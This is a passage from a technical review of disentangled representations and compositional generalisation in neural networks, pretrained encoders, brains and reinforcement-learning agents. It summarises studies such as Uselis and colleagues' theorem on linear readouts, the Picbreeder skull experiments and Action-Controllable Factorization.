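If u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the two steps have nothing in common and the score is 1. If v is (1, 1) instead, the score is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The score is lowest, at 0.5, when both steps have the same effect. They also measured how well a linear readout could recover x and y from each layer, and the area of the parallelogram spanned by u and v, which shows how much a layer stretches each part of the grid.

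The factorisation score and the readout's accuracy both declined with depth, so the layers gradually mixed coordinates that had started out separate. The area measure became very uneven, especially inside the missing square. Drawing a spot does not require this mixing. In a correct image, moving the spot a step right and moving it a step up change the pixels in patterns at right angles to each other, so the factorisation score would be 1.

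Mixing may still be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a single handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it blended the pictures at the two ends of the gap, although the codes in its layers stayed smooth. This experiment left out a range of one factor rather than a combination of factors, but it too suggests that the basic problem is that the network memorises pictures.

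### Two remedies that worked

As a first remedy, Liang and colleagues changed the network by giving each value of x and each value of y its own 28-by-28 pattern, 56 in all, from which the later layers had to build the picture. They also added two penalties, one favouring patterns that are the product of a single column and a single row of numbers, and the other discouraging those numbers from varying much. The patterns became stripes, a vertical one for each x and a horizontal one for each y, and the decoder could then draw spots in the missing region.

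Without penalties, this network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on unseen ones. The first penalty alone helped only slightly. The second helped much more but increased the error on familiar positions. Using both worked best, even when the missing region was in a corner, where the decoder cannot rely on familiar positions on every side.

For the second remedy, the researchers changed only the training data, adding pictures of the stripes, each showing one coordinate without the other. A decoder trained only on stripes drew a plus sign when it received both coordinates, even in the region it had never seen. After training on some ordinary spots from outside that region, it drew single spots inside it too.

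Stripes are useful because a network can combine them to make a spot. Early layers can add a vertical stripe to a horizontal one, and later layers can keep only the place where they cross. If each stripe has brightness 1, the sum is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere along the stripes. Subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the crossing. The layers that Liang and colleagues inspected showed this progression from stripes to spots.

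To place 90% of spots correctly in an image N pixels wide, a decoder trained only on spots needed a number of pictures that grew roughly as N³. Adding stripes to the training data made the number grow only in proportion to N. The decoder then needed 2N stripes and about 7N spots, or 252 pictures in total for N = 28.

Both remedies require someone to know the factors in advance. It is also unclear what the equivalent of a stripe would be in other data, because no photograph shows a position without an object in it. Liang and colleagues call the task a toy and do not expect one solution to work for every kind of interaction.

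### What an unconstrained readout can do

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, give a theoretical explanation for this kind of failure. They study kernel models, which approximate the behaviour of very wide networks and in which training adjusts only a linear readout on top of fixed features. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many factor values the inputs share, which is true if each value has its own unit.

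For two factors, they prove that the model's output on the training examples has the form

f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term lets the model fit any training data. On an unseen pair this term is missing, so the output is the sum f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), however flexible the model was in training. In the spot-of-light example, each pixel is then a value for the column plus a value for the row, so the resulting image is an overlay of the two.

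These models therefore cannot solve some tasks, such as judging whether two items belong to the same class. For two items A and B from different classes, the output should be 1 for (A, A) and (B, B) and 0 for (A, B) and (B, A). But any additive function gives the first two pairs the same total as the last two, while the correct totals are 2 and 0. If training includes none of these pairs, the model cannot get all of them right. With more than two factors, the model can also use smaller combinations it has seen, so it can learn some rules in which one factor determines which of the others matters.

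A purely additive task can go wrong too. Suppose a model has to add two numbers between −4 and 4 that it knows only as symbols, and trains on all pairs in which at least one member comes from a set of p values. If both the full range and the smaller set average zero, then for unseen pairs the model multiplies the correct sum by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S measures how strongly the features represent each single number and not the pair as a whole. It can be at most ½. If S = 0.4 and the model trains only on pairs that include a 0, then p = 1 and m = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so its answer to 3 + 3 is 4. With p = 3 its answer is about 5.1. The training examples are all correct, but the model has stored part of each answer in the pair term, which is no use for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

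Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on ordinary deep networks with pairs of handwritten digits or small photographs. As predicted, the networks' answers were too small by a roughly constant factor, and training on more of the pairs reduced the error. Moving the digits closer together increased the error, presumably because the network then represented them more as a unit. In another task, a context signal determined which of two features mattered, and the networks did worse than chance on the hardest split. The context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers, and the networks relied on this shortcut, which gave the wrong answer for every unseen combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that sensitivity to such details may explain why studies of disentangled codes disagree so much.

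### When success is guaranteed

If the way the parts combine is fixed in advance, composition can be guaranteed. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider data of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each function φ turns the description of one component into an intermediate picture, and C combines these pictures. In their example, the components are two coloured shapes on a black background, and C places the first in front of the second. If C is plain addition, the decoder is additive, and the reasoning behind the 28 examples also applies to pictures.

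Their theorem covers more general rules as well. A model that fits the training data perfectly will also be correct on all combinations if three main conditions hold:

- the model uses the true combining rule C,
- every possible version of each component occurs somewhere in training, and
- the training pictures reveal each component completely.

The third condition matters when one shape can hide another. If the two shapes always overlap, part of the rear one may never be visible, and the model has no way to learn what it looks like. (The theorem also needs smooth functions and one known starting point, although the experiments worked without the latter.)

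In one experiment, one shape varied freely while the other stayed the same or nearly so. The researchers compared a single large network with a model that drew each shape separately and then combined them. Both received the true factor values and had about the same number of parameters:

| Training data | Model | R² on familiar combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Single network | 0.93 | 0.93 |
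| Random combinations | Separate shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| One shape varies at a time | Single network | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| One shape varies at a time | Separate shapes | 0.96 | 0.95 |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average picture. Since the code was perfect in every case, the difference in the last two rows comes from the decoder. Leaving out some positions of one shape entirely lowered the better model's R² to 0.90, with the errors exactly at those positions. A more realistic combining rule, with transparency, broke the third condition but still gave an R² of 0.98, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

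This guarantee does not cover squares on the right, because the theorem's components are whole objects, and each must appear in training with every combination of its own properties. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that a model with a built-in tendency to treat all positions alike might handle some of these missing combinations.

### Whether more varied data is enough

With random combinations, even the single network in that experiment did well, so variety might be able to replace a built-in rule. The formula for the memorisation leak is consistent with this, because m approaches 1 as p grows. Montero and colleagues' 2021 paper also cites an older result in which models of invented languages handled new combinations equally well with entangled and disentangled codes, as long as the training set was rich enough. However, the N³ growth in the light-spot experiment soon becomes impractical,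 even for two factors.

*Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) examines variety in the number of factors. In a simulated world, a few hidden variables jointly determine what an agent observes, and the agent has to infer one of them. The variables interact. For example, morning sunlight could mean that the alarm is about to ring or that you have overslept, depending on the season.

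Schwarcz compared two networks that both received a full description of the interactions between variables, and found that this information was not enough to ensure good performance. A fully trained recurrent network, which updates an internal state after each observation, reached the best possible accuracy. A network with random internal connections, in which only the readout was trained, did no better than a method that updates its belief about each variable separately. With two interacting variables, this second network also assigned high confidence to wrong answers in a substantial share of cases.

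In a further experiment, the system had to learn the interactions itself. Each variable had its own set of learned vectors, and a fixed rule, the dot product, determined how any two variables interacted. Schwarcz set aside a tenth of the variables, which appeared in training but never together and never as the variable to infer, and tested the system on combinations of only these variables. The system succeeded when the world contained enough variables. With too few, it learned the training variables but did not generalise to the new combinations.

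Variety therefore helped a system that already had a rule for combining pairs, but this does not show that variety alone is enough. The world was also small and artificial. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Lippl and Stachenfeld tested large pretrained models, which were trained on far more varied data.

### What the code leaves open

A disentangled representation assigns a sensible code to every unseen combination of factors, but it does not determine what a decoder or readout does with that code. An unconstrained network could fit the 28 training examples from the grid world perfectly and still give any answer for the other 972 states. A decoder that composes its output from the factors and one that looks up stored pictures can use the same code and have the same training error.

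A decoder that receives shape and position as separate numbers still has to learn a rule for combining them. For a square on the right, the rule is how to draw any given shape at any given place. The successful experiments supplied such a rule through the decoder's structure or through pictures of each factor alone, and sometimes a network learned one from a wide range of combinations. The next section covers a result in the other direction, that linear readouts can succeed on unseen combinations only if the code is separated.

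## What is found inside pretrained models and brains

Most widely used image and language models were trained without a disentangling penalty, and brains develop without one too, but researchers can still check whether these systems separate factors. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved that an encoder must separate the factors for simple readouts to work reliably on unseen combinations, which gives a reason to expect such separation.

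### What reliable linear readouts require

The theorem concerns an encoder whose training is over. A linear readout then learns to tell each factor's value from the code, using examples of only some combinations. People use CLIP in much this way, with the code of a caption such as "a photo of a cat" supplying the readout's weights. Uselis and colleagues ask for three things:

- Divisibility: for every combination of factor values, there is a region of the code space where the readout outputs that combination.
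- Transferability: the readout is correct on all combinations, whichever permitted training set it learned from.
- Stability: readouts that learned from different permitted training sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

With k factors of two values each, there are 2^k combinations. The theorem covers two kinds of training set. The first contains any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The second contains one combination plus the k that differ from it in a single factor. For ten factors, the second kind has 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

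If all three requirements hold, the code must be a linear factorisation, the sum of one vector per factor value:

z(c₁, …, c_k) = u₁(c₁) + … + u_k(c_k).

The direction in which the code moves when one factor changes must also be at right angles to the direction for every other factor. Two codes for an object that is red or blue, and on the left or the right, show why the angle matters:

| Object | Right-angled code | Slanted code |
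|---|---|---|
| Red, left | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red, right | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue, left | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) |
| Blue, right | (1, 1) | (1.6, 1) |

Suppose we train a position readout on every object except the red one on the right. Long training puts its boundary halfway between the closest examples on the two sides, which here are the two blue objects. In the right-angled code, the boundary is where the first number equals 0.5, and the readout classifies the missing object correctly. In the slanted code, the boundary is at 1.1, but the red object on the right has a first number of 1, so the readout places it on the left. If the blue object on the right is missing instead, the readout makes no mistake on the slanted code.

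The proof uses a known property of gradient descent. If a linear classifier can separate its training examples perfectly, long training turns it towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. In a training set built around the red object on the left, only one example is on the right, so it must be among the nearest to the position boundary. Every combination is the only example on its side in some permitted training set, and stability makes the boundary the same in all of these sets, so all combinations are equally far from it. Further geometry shows that a change of position always moves the code straight across the boundary by the same vector. A change of colour does not alter the distance to the boundary, so it must move the code parallel to the boundary, at right angles to a change of position.

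A readout can classify new combinations correctly even when the two directions are not at right angles. If the slant in the table is 0.2 instead of 0.6, the directions are about 79 degrees apart, and a readout trained on any three of the four objects still classifies the fourth correctly. Right angles are necessary only if retraining on another permitted set must leave every probability unchanged, a stability requirement the paper calls an idealisation.

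The theorem also assumes two values per factor, a linear readout and an encoder that stays fixed. People usually train an encoder once, on a single data set. Under the theorem's assumptions, a right-angled linear factorisation is sufficient as well as necessary.

A separate result is that the code must have at least k dimensions for linear readouts to recognise every combination of k factors, however many values each factor has. For example, two dimensions are too few for three two-valued factors. Each readout's boundary in a two-dimensional code is a straight line, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but there are eight combinations.

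### How this geometry fits the earlier definitions

A code with this geometry is disentangled under the symmetry definition, because changing a factor moves the code only within that factor's subspace, and subspaces at right angles share no direction. With two values per factor, the code also meets the linear version of the definition, because after we subtract the average code, changing a factor only reverses the sign of one component. With more values, a step such as the one from the last column back to the first may not be linear.

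The code is also modular and explicit if a "part" can be a subspace. Rotating the whole code preserves every right angle, so a code with this geometry can still score near zero on DCI disentanglement, as the earlier rotated code did. The geometry does not depend on how often each combination occurs, so it does not require statistical independence.

The symmetry definition does not require these right angles. For example, the mixed code from the grid world, (x + y, y + c, x + c), is a sum of one vector per factor value, but its three directions are only 60 degrees apart.

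### Measurements on image encoders

Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing encoders come to this geometry. They tested the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from captioned images, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. The test images came from a coloured version of dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, a set of realistic computer-generated animal images. To estimate the vector for a value such as "red", they subtracted the overall average code from each code, then averaged the results for all red objects. They kept only the directions that the linear readouts use, and rescaled them so that a few strong ones would not dominate.

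The sums of these vectors explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variance in the codes, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The ranges overlap, but the trained models consistently beat the baseline. Roughly half of the variance remains unexplained, so these encoders are far from the ideal.

The directions for different factors had an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction. Directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles anyway, so a low figure means little by itself. But an encoder with random weights averaged 0.32, so training does seem to separate the factors. Within a single factor, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.55. Position, size and other ordered factors each took up at most four dimensions, and often no more than two.

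To test generalisation, the researchers trained linear readouts on a tenth of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three data sets, encoders that fitted the linear factorisation better were also more accurate on unseen combinations. The random encoder did badly on both measures. The trend persisted when they varied the share of training combinations from 0.1% to 99.9%.

Part of this correlation follows from how the fit was calculated, because it covers only the directions that the readouts use. If each readout responds only to its own factor, such as colour, the code along those directions is automatically a sum of one term per factor. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so this correlation, like the earlier ones across models, does not show that the geometry causes the better accuracy.

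### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

A network can end in a well-organised code even if the computation inside it is disorganised. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training tends to produce this internal disorder even when the output is perfect, which they call the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, with several unconnected mechanisms. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. "Factored" here resembles modularity, but it applies to the weights and all the layers of a network, while most definitions of disentanglement apply to a single code.

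Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights and wiring of the chosen networks to produce the next generation. The process had no fixed target, and one line of pictures happened to lead to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull network in ordinary layers, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture, which it did with a skull that looks identical to the original.

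These networks are unusually easy to inspect because a neuron's activity across all the pixels forms a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas every single-weight change in the trained network distorts the picture with no obvious meaning.

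Individual neurons might be the wrong axes to examine, as in a rotated code, so Kumar and colleagues also examined principal components and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered. They attribute the difference mostly to the order of learning. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, so later pictures inherited it. Evolution alone doesn't explain the difference, because in an earlier study they cite, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it had to reach a fixed target picture.

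### How far the skull resembles a large model

The step from the skull to large models is an analogy, supported by examples of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times it was tried, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer had this problem. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. These examples come from a handful of attempts on models that have since been superseded, and such failures can have many causes. Kumar and colleagues reply that fixing a behaviour does not show that the mechanism behind it has been unified, since the trained skull network's output is also perfect. This is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test through behaviour.

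The skull may also be an unrepresentative case. A network that learns only one picture gains little from encoding its symmetry, because storing each half separately does not increase training error, whereas a large model is trained on many different examples of the same regularity. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough data might unify the separate mechanisms, but expect disorder to persist where data are sparse, for example at the frontier of research. Thomas (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory alone in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, arguing that training for accurate prediction puts little pressure on a model to organise its internal representations by cause.

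Studies of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello show how both sides could be right. The model learned to encode the state of the board from the moves alone. According to a later analysis that Kumar and colleagues cite, it computes that state with a large collection of local rules, such as one that applies only when a certain square has just been played and two particular neighbours are occupied. A readout can find an orderly code in such a model even though many separate rules produce it. Uselis and colleagues' results concern the code, while Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis mostly concerns the computation.

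### Getting more orderly networks from gradient descent

Later work suggests that the disorder can be avoided. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the wiring of the evolved networks, reset most of the weights and trained the networks by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many of the internal patterns became symmetrical. They also started from dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, in one case reducing 5,477 weights to 343. This also made the patterns more regular, but only near a particular network depth for each picture.

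Their score is the share of weights that one can disturb while a vision-language model still recognises the object. At the same network size, three standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, a butterfly and an apple, while theirs scored above zero on all three. However, a weight with almost no effect would pass this test, so the score measures robustness at least as much as separation.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a training penalty instead. A small autoencoder learns to compress the main network's internal activity, while the main network learns to make that activity easy to compress. Networks that drew the butterfly became visibly more regular, though not with every random seed. Two of the paper's four researchers also helped to propose the original hypothesis.

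They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run needed 98,000 steps to solve 99% of the unseen problems. Adding the best version of the new penalty reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, one version of the penalty prevented seven of eight runs from generalising within the time allowed. The penalty encourages regular activity, which isn't the same as separating factors, so the faster learning is only indirect evidence that separation helps.

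Lehman and Stanley (2026), who are among the hypothesis's originators, tested a more specific benefit in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and the researchers suspected that entanglement partly causes this. In their simplest experiment, a hand-built network represents |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so changing one later weight changes the slope on both sides of zero. They repeatedly retrained it on positive x only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back, and then tested it on negative x. It forgot much less than a network that had learned |x| by gradient descent.

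The advantage depended on the new task. The hand-built network needed at least five small steps between the two slopes to resist forgetting. When the target was a saw-tooth wave, which does not share the symmetry, the hand-built network forgot more than the trained one. The Picbreeder networks also forgot less when the new pictures were natural variations, such as an open mouth, but all the networks forgot a lot when the new picture had an X on one side of the skull.

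Most of these variations came from changing a weight in the evolved network, which could have made the test too easy for that network. Lehman and Stanley checked this with two new targets from an image-editing model, and the evolved network still forgot less. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more. These controls make it more plausible that organisation itself matters, at least in small networks and for changes that fit how the network is organised.

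### Language models and sparse autoencoders

In a language model, a factor might be the sentiment of a text or the profession of a person it mentions. Many researchers work with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction in its internal representation. Uselis and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for this pattern, but they measured only image encoders.

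Language models probably represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. This is possible because the requirement for at least k dimensions applies only if every combination of concepts must be readable. Suppose a two-dimensional code stores three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart, and adds up the arrows for whichever concepts are present. A readout can detect each concept by testing whether the sum points partly along its arrow. This works when any one or two concepts are present. When all three are present, the arrows cancel out, and the code is the same as when none is present. If all three rarely occur together, the model loses little. Researchers call storing more concepts than dimensions superposition, and it means that single dimensions respond to several unrelated concepts.

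Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for undoing superposition. They rebuild a model's internal activity from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one concept. Uselis and colleagues cite several 2025 studies that found such single-concept entries in vision-language models.

But the training objective rewards sparsity rather than separation. If red objects are usually on the left, one entry for "red and on the left" describes them more sparsely than two entries for "red" and "left". A factor can also need more than one entry. Uselis and colleagues mention a 2025 finding that some features in language models span several dimensions, like the circle code for a cyclic factor. An entry for a single direction can capture only part of such a feature.

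A stricter test is to change one part of the code and see whether everything else stays the same. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) runs this test on two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. The prompts first state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later ask the model to complete the same sentence. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training. If the two answers depend on separate subspaces, disrupting either subspace should remove only the answer that depends on it. A linear probe cannot establish this, because it shows that information is present but not that the model uses it.

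GPT-4o's word replacements suggest how entanglement might appear in a model's output. Kumar and colleagues asked it to change the first, third, fifth and seventh words of a sentence that began "I am". It changed "I" to "You" or "We" but also changed "am" to match, against the instruction. Grammar and word choice depend on each other in ordinary text, so it makes sense for a model to link them. As with correlated factors in pictures, such a link may reflect the data rather than a flaw in training.

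### Single neurons and groups of neurons

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) directly compared a disentangling model, a β-VAE, with recordings of 159 neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain. The monkeys had looked at 2,100 photographs of faces, and the model learned from the same photographs without labels. Its dimensions came to control features such as age, hairstyle and smiling. The researchers predicted each neuron's firing rate from these dimensions and checked how far the prediction relied on a single one, much as the completeness score in DCI does.

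The β-VAE matched the neurons better than every other model tested, including a plain VAE, a supervised recognition network and a handcrafted model of faces. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from the score of equally small groups of real neurons compared with the whole set. When the researchers replaced individual neurons' activity with linear mixtures of the neurons' activity, the score fell sharply, so the match depends on individual neurons and not just on the information in the whole group. Across 400 β-VAEs, more disentangled models matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96.

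The dimensions did not always have a clear meaning for people. When raters chose from 17 labels, an average of 32% agreed on the same one for a dimension, compared with about 12% by chance. The experiment covered only faces and one brain area, and it was observational. It shows that these neurons and the model arrange facial features similarly, but not that this arrangement helps the monkeys recognise faces.

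Deeper in the brain, the separation seems to take another form. Higgins and colleagues (2022) review recordings by Bernardi and colleagues (2020) from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a task. The task variables had separate directions in the neurons' combined activity, but, as in a rotated code, these directions did not line up with single neurons. The monkeys performed better when this geometry was clearer, whereas ordinary measures of how much a decoder could read out did not track their performance. Courellis and colleagues (2024) reported that abstract representations also emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference.

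The link with success makes it more likely that the arrangement matters to the animal, but attention or better learning could improve both the arrangement and the animal's success. A stronger experiment would disturb the arrangement while leaving the information intact, but this is much harder to do in a brain than in an artificial network.

A match with a β-VAE also does not show how the brain learned its code. The 2022 review cites work by Johnston and Fusi (2021) in which similar codes arose from supervised training on many tasks. Bernardi and colleagues found the same geometry in the last layer of a network trained by rewards. Neither method reconstructs images or limits information as a β-VAE does. An animal that has to solve many tasks could therefore develop a disentangled code without any direct pressure to disentangle.

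## Experiments with agents: transfer, planning and control

The studies of pretrained models and brains show how representations are arranged. A stronger test of whether disentanglement helps is to give an agent a disentangled representation and see whether it acts better. Few experiments do exactly this. Many measure only whether an agent's experience helps to separate the factors, or add a disentangled representation along with other improvements.

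### Why separate factors should help an agent

An agent that plans has to predict what its actions will do. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The grid world with ten columns, ten rows and ten hues has 1,000 states, so a table of T has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries for each action.

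A factored Markov decision process splits this function into one smaller function per factor:

T(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Tᵢ(sᵢ′ | pa(sᵢ′), a).

Here sᵢ′ is the next value of factor i, and its parents pa(sᵢ′) are the current factors needed to predict it. The fewer parents each factor has, the smaller the tables:

| What the next values depend on | Entries per action |
|---|---|
| One table for the whole state | 1,000,000 |
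| Each factor depends on all three current factors | 3 × 1,000 × 10 = 30,000 |
| The column depends on column and row, the others only on themselves | 1,000 + 100 + 100 = 1,200 |
| Each factor depends only on itself | 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 |

A fourth factor with ten values would raise the largest figure to 100 million and the smallest to 400. An agent has to estimate these entries from experience, so it can learn a factored model from far fewer steps than an unfactored one.

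A factored process can also represent worlds that the symmetry definition cannot split. In the factored process for Dean and colleagues' walled grid, the row is a parent of the column.

The choice of code still matters, especially when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a step to the right succeeds 90% of the time. In the mixed code (x + y, y + c, x + c), a successful step changes both the first and third numbers, and a failed step changes neither. Treating the two changes as independent would give an 18% chance that only one number changes, which never happens.

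Algorithms from the late 1990s onwards use this structure and provably learn faster. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) point out in *From Pixels to Factors* that these algorithms need a person to specify the factors. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, can start from pixels, but it cannot use the factors because it is not given them.

### Transfer with a code learned beforehand

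One way to get factors from pixels is to train a disentangling model first and give its codes to the agent. Higgins, Pal and colleagues did this with a β-VAE in *DARLA* (2017) to improve zero-shot transfer, in which an agent trained on one version of a task has to perform another without further training. If only the colour of the walls changes, and that colour has its own dimension in the code, a policy that ignores this dimension should work as before.

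Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues note that pretraining of this kind assumes that the learned variables will be useful for making decisions. This is doubtful for a β-VAE, whose code may omit small but important details, such as a warning lamp. Echchahed and Castro (2025) write in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a code with too little information prevents an agent from reaching the best policy, while one with too much can slow its learning.

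Later evidence from robot images gave only limited support to the hope that disentangled representations would transfer easily. Dittadi and colleagues found at best a minor link between disentanglement and accuracy on real photographs. They tested only readouts, not whether a robot completed a task.

### Learning factors by acting

An agent can also use its own actions to find the factors, which ties the representation to what the agent can control. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argued that an agent needs to see transitions to learn how its actions work. Thomas, Pondard and colleagues had already proposed a training objective based on a similar idea in *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017). They assume that some aspects of the world each have a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that changes that aspect and little else.

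Their model learns a set of features f₁, …, f_K together with one policy for each. The selectivity of feature k for an action that leads from s to s′ is the average of

|f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)|.

Selectivity is the change in feature k divided by the total change in all features. With the code (x, y, c), a step right changes only the first number, so that number has a selectivity of 1. In the mixed code, the same step changes two numbers by one each, so each has a selectivity of 0.5. Training rewards high selectivity and, in most of the experiments, accurate reconstruction.

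In one experiment, the agent moved a small square around a 12-by-12-pixel grid. Two of the model's four features came to track the square's column, and the other two its row. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the pictures just as well but did not separate the coordinates. The method still worked when half of the agent's actions had no effect or were replaced by random ones. It also recovered the coordinates of two handwritten digits that moved independently, this time without a reconstruction objective.

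The follow-up by Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, represents each controllable change by a vector instead of a fixed feature number. The researchers gave the agent two identical "up" actions and a combined "down and left" action. The model represented both "up" actions as the same change and the combined action in terms of "down" and "left".

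Three-step policies worked less well, because the model found only some of the possible changes. The researchers described the learning algorithm as unstable and wondered whether it enforced separation too strictly. Longer policies also weaken the selectivity criterion. In the mixed code, the sequence of a step right, a step up and a colour step back changes only the first number, so its selectivity is 1 even though the code mixes the factors.

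These experiments used simple grids and mazes, and the researchers did not try to make the agents win the games. The experiments show that actions can reveal factors, but not that the resulting representation makes an agent more successful.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues look for the same kind of factors with Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), which compares each action with doing nothing. Their example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour, which sometimes flickers or changes colour by itself. Pressing the power switch makes a change of power much more likely but does not affect the chance of a colour change.

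To illustrate the comparison, suppose the power changes with probability 0.9 after someone presses its switch and 0.1 otherwise, while the colour changes with probability 0.2 either way.

| What happens | Power switch pressed | Nothing pressed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power changes, colour stays | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 9 |
| Power changes, colour changes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 9 |
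| Power stays, colour stays | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1/9 |
| Power stays, colour changes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 1/9 |

The ratio depends only on the power, because the probability of the colour change appears in both columns and cancels. In general, if action a affects only factor j, and a₀ is the action of doing nothing, then

T(s′ | s, a) / T(s′ | s, a₀) = Tⱼ(sⱼ′ | s, a) / Tⱼ(sⱼ′ | s, a₀).

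The same cancellation works for pictures if each picture corresponds to exactly one state, because converting state probabilities into picture probabilities multiplies the numerator and denominator of the ratio by the same factor.

ACF estimates these ratios by learning to distinguish transitions that followed one action from those that followed another action or no action. The model scores each transition with a sum of terms, one per dimension of the code. It also learns to predict the next code and to infer which action occurred between two pictures.

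Under the paper's theorem, each dimension of the code then stores one factor, up to reordering and a smooth, reversible rescaling. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The possible states form one connected continuous region, and both the process that produces pictures and the encoder are smooth and reversible.
- For every factor, some action changes it in a way that differs enough from its natural behaviour.
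- The model's terms match the true dynamics of the factors.
- For each action, the learned difference from doing nothing involves only one dimension of the code.

The last condition is the most demanding because it concerns the solution training finds rather than the world. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their classifiers encourage solutions that meet it. The theorem also does not strictly cover their main test worlds, where positions are discrete and some actions affect two factors at once.

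The researchers tested ACF on 32-by-32-pixel images from three such worlds, using 150,000 transitions in each. In Taxi, a taxi picks up a passenger on a five-by-five grid, and the passenger can move only inside the taxi. In FourRooms, the agent can turn, so the coordinate that "forward" changes depends on which way it faces. DoorKey adds a key and a door. The researchers trained small networks to predict each true factor from each code dimension, then checked whether each dimension predicted one factor well and the others badly.

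ACF separated the factors better than three baselines in all three worlds. One baseline was a general contrastive method. Another, DMS, explicitly searches for sparse dependencies but assumes that they are the same in every state, and it had trouble converging in FourRooms. The third learned to predict transitions but had no objective for separating the factors.

DoorKey was the hardest world. On average, each dimension explained 57% of the variance in its matched factor and 25% of the variance in whichever other factor it predicted best. Part of the shortfall arose because the door never moves during an episode and the agent cannot control its position. DMS does not depend on control, so it partly recovered the door's position.

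The DoorKey ablation is less favourable to the paper's main idea. Removing the ratio loss, which compares acting with doing nothing, reduced the explained variance from 57% to 51%, with standard deviations of 4 and 8 points over five runs. Removing the next-code prediction instead reduced it to 20%. The comparison with inaction may therefore contribute less than ordinary prediction, at least in DoorKey. The researchers measured how well the factors were recovered, but did not test whether agents using ACF codes earned more reward or learned faster.

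### World models that obey group laws

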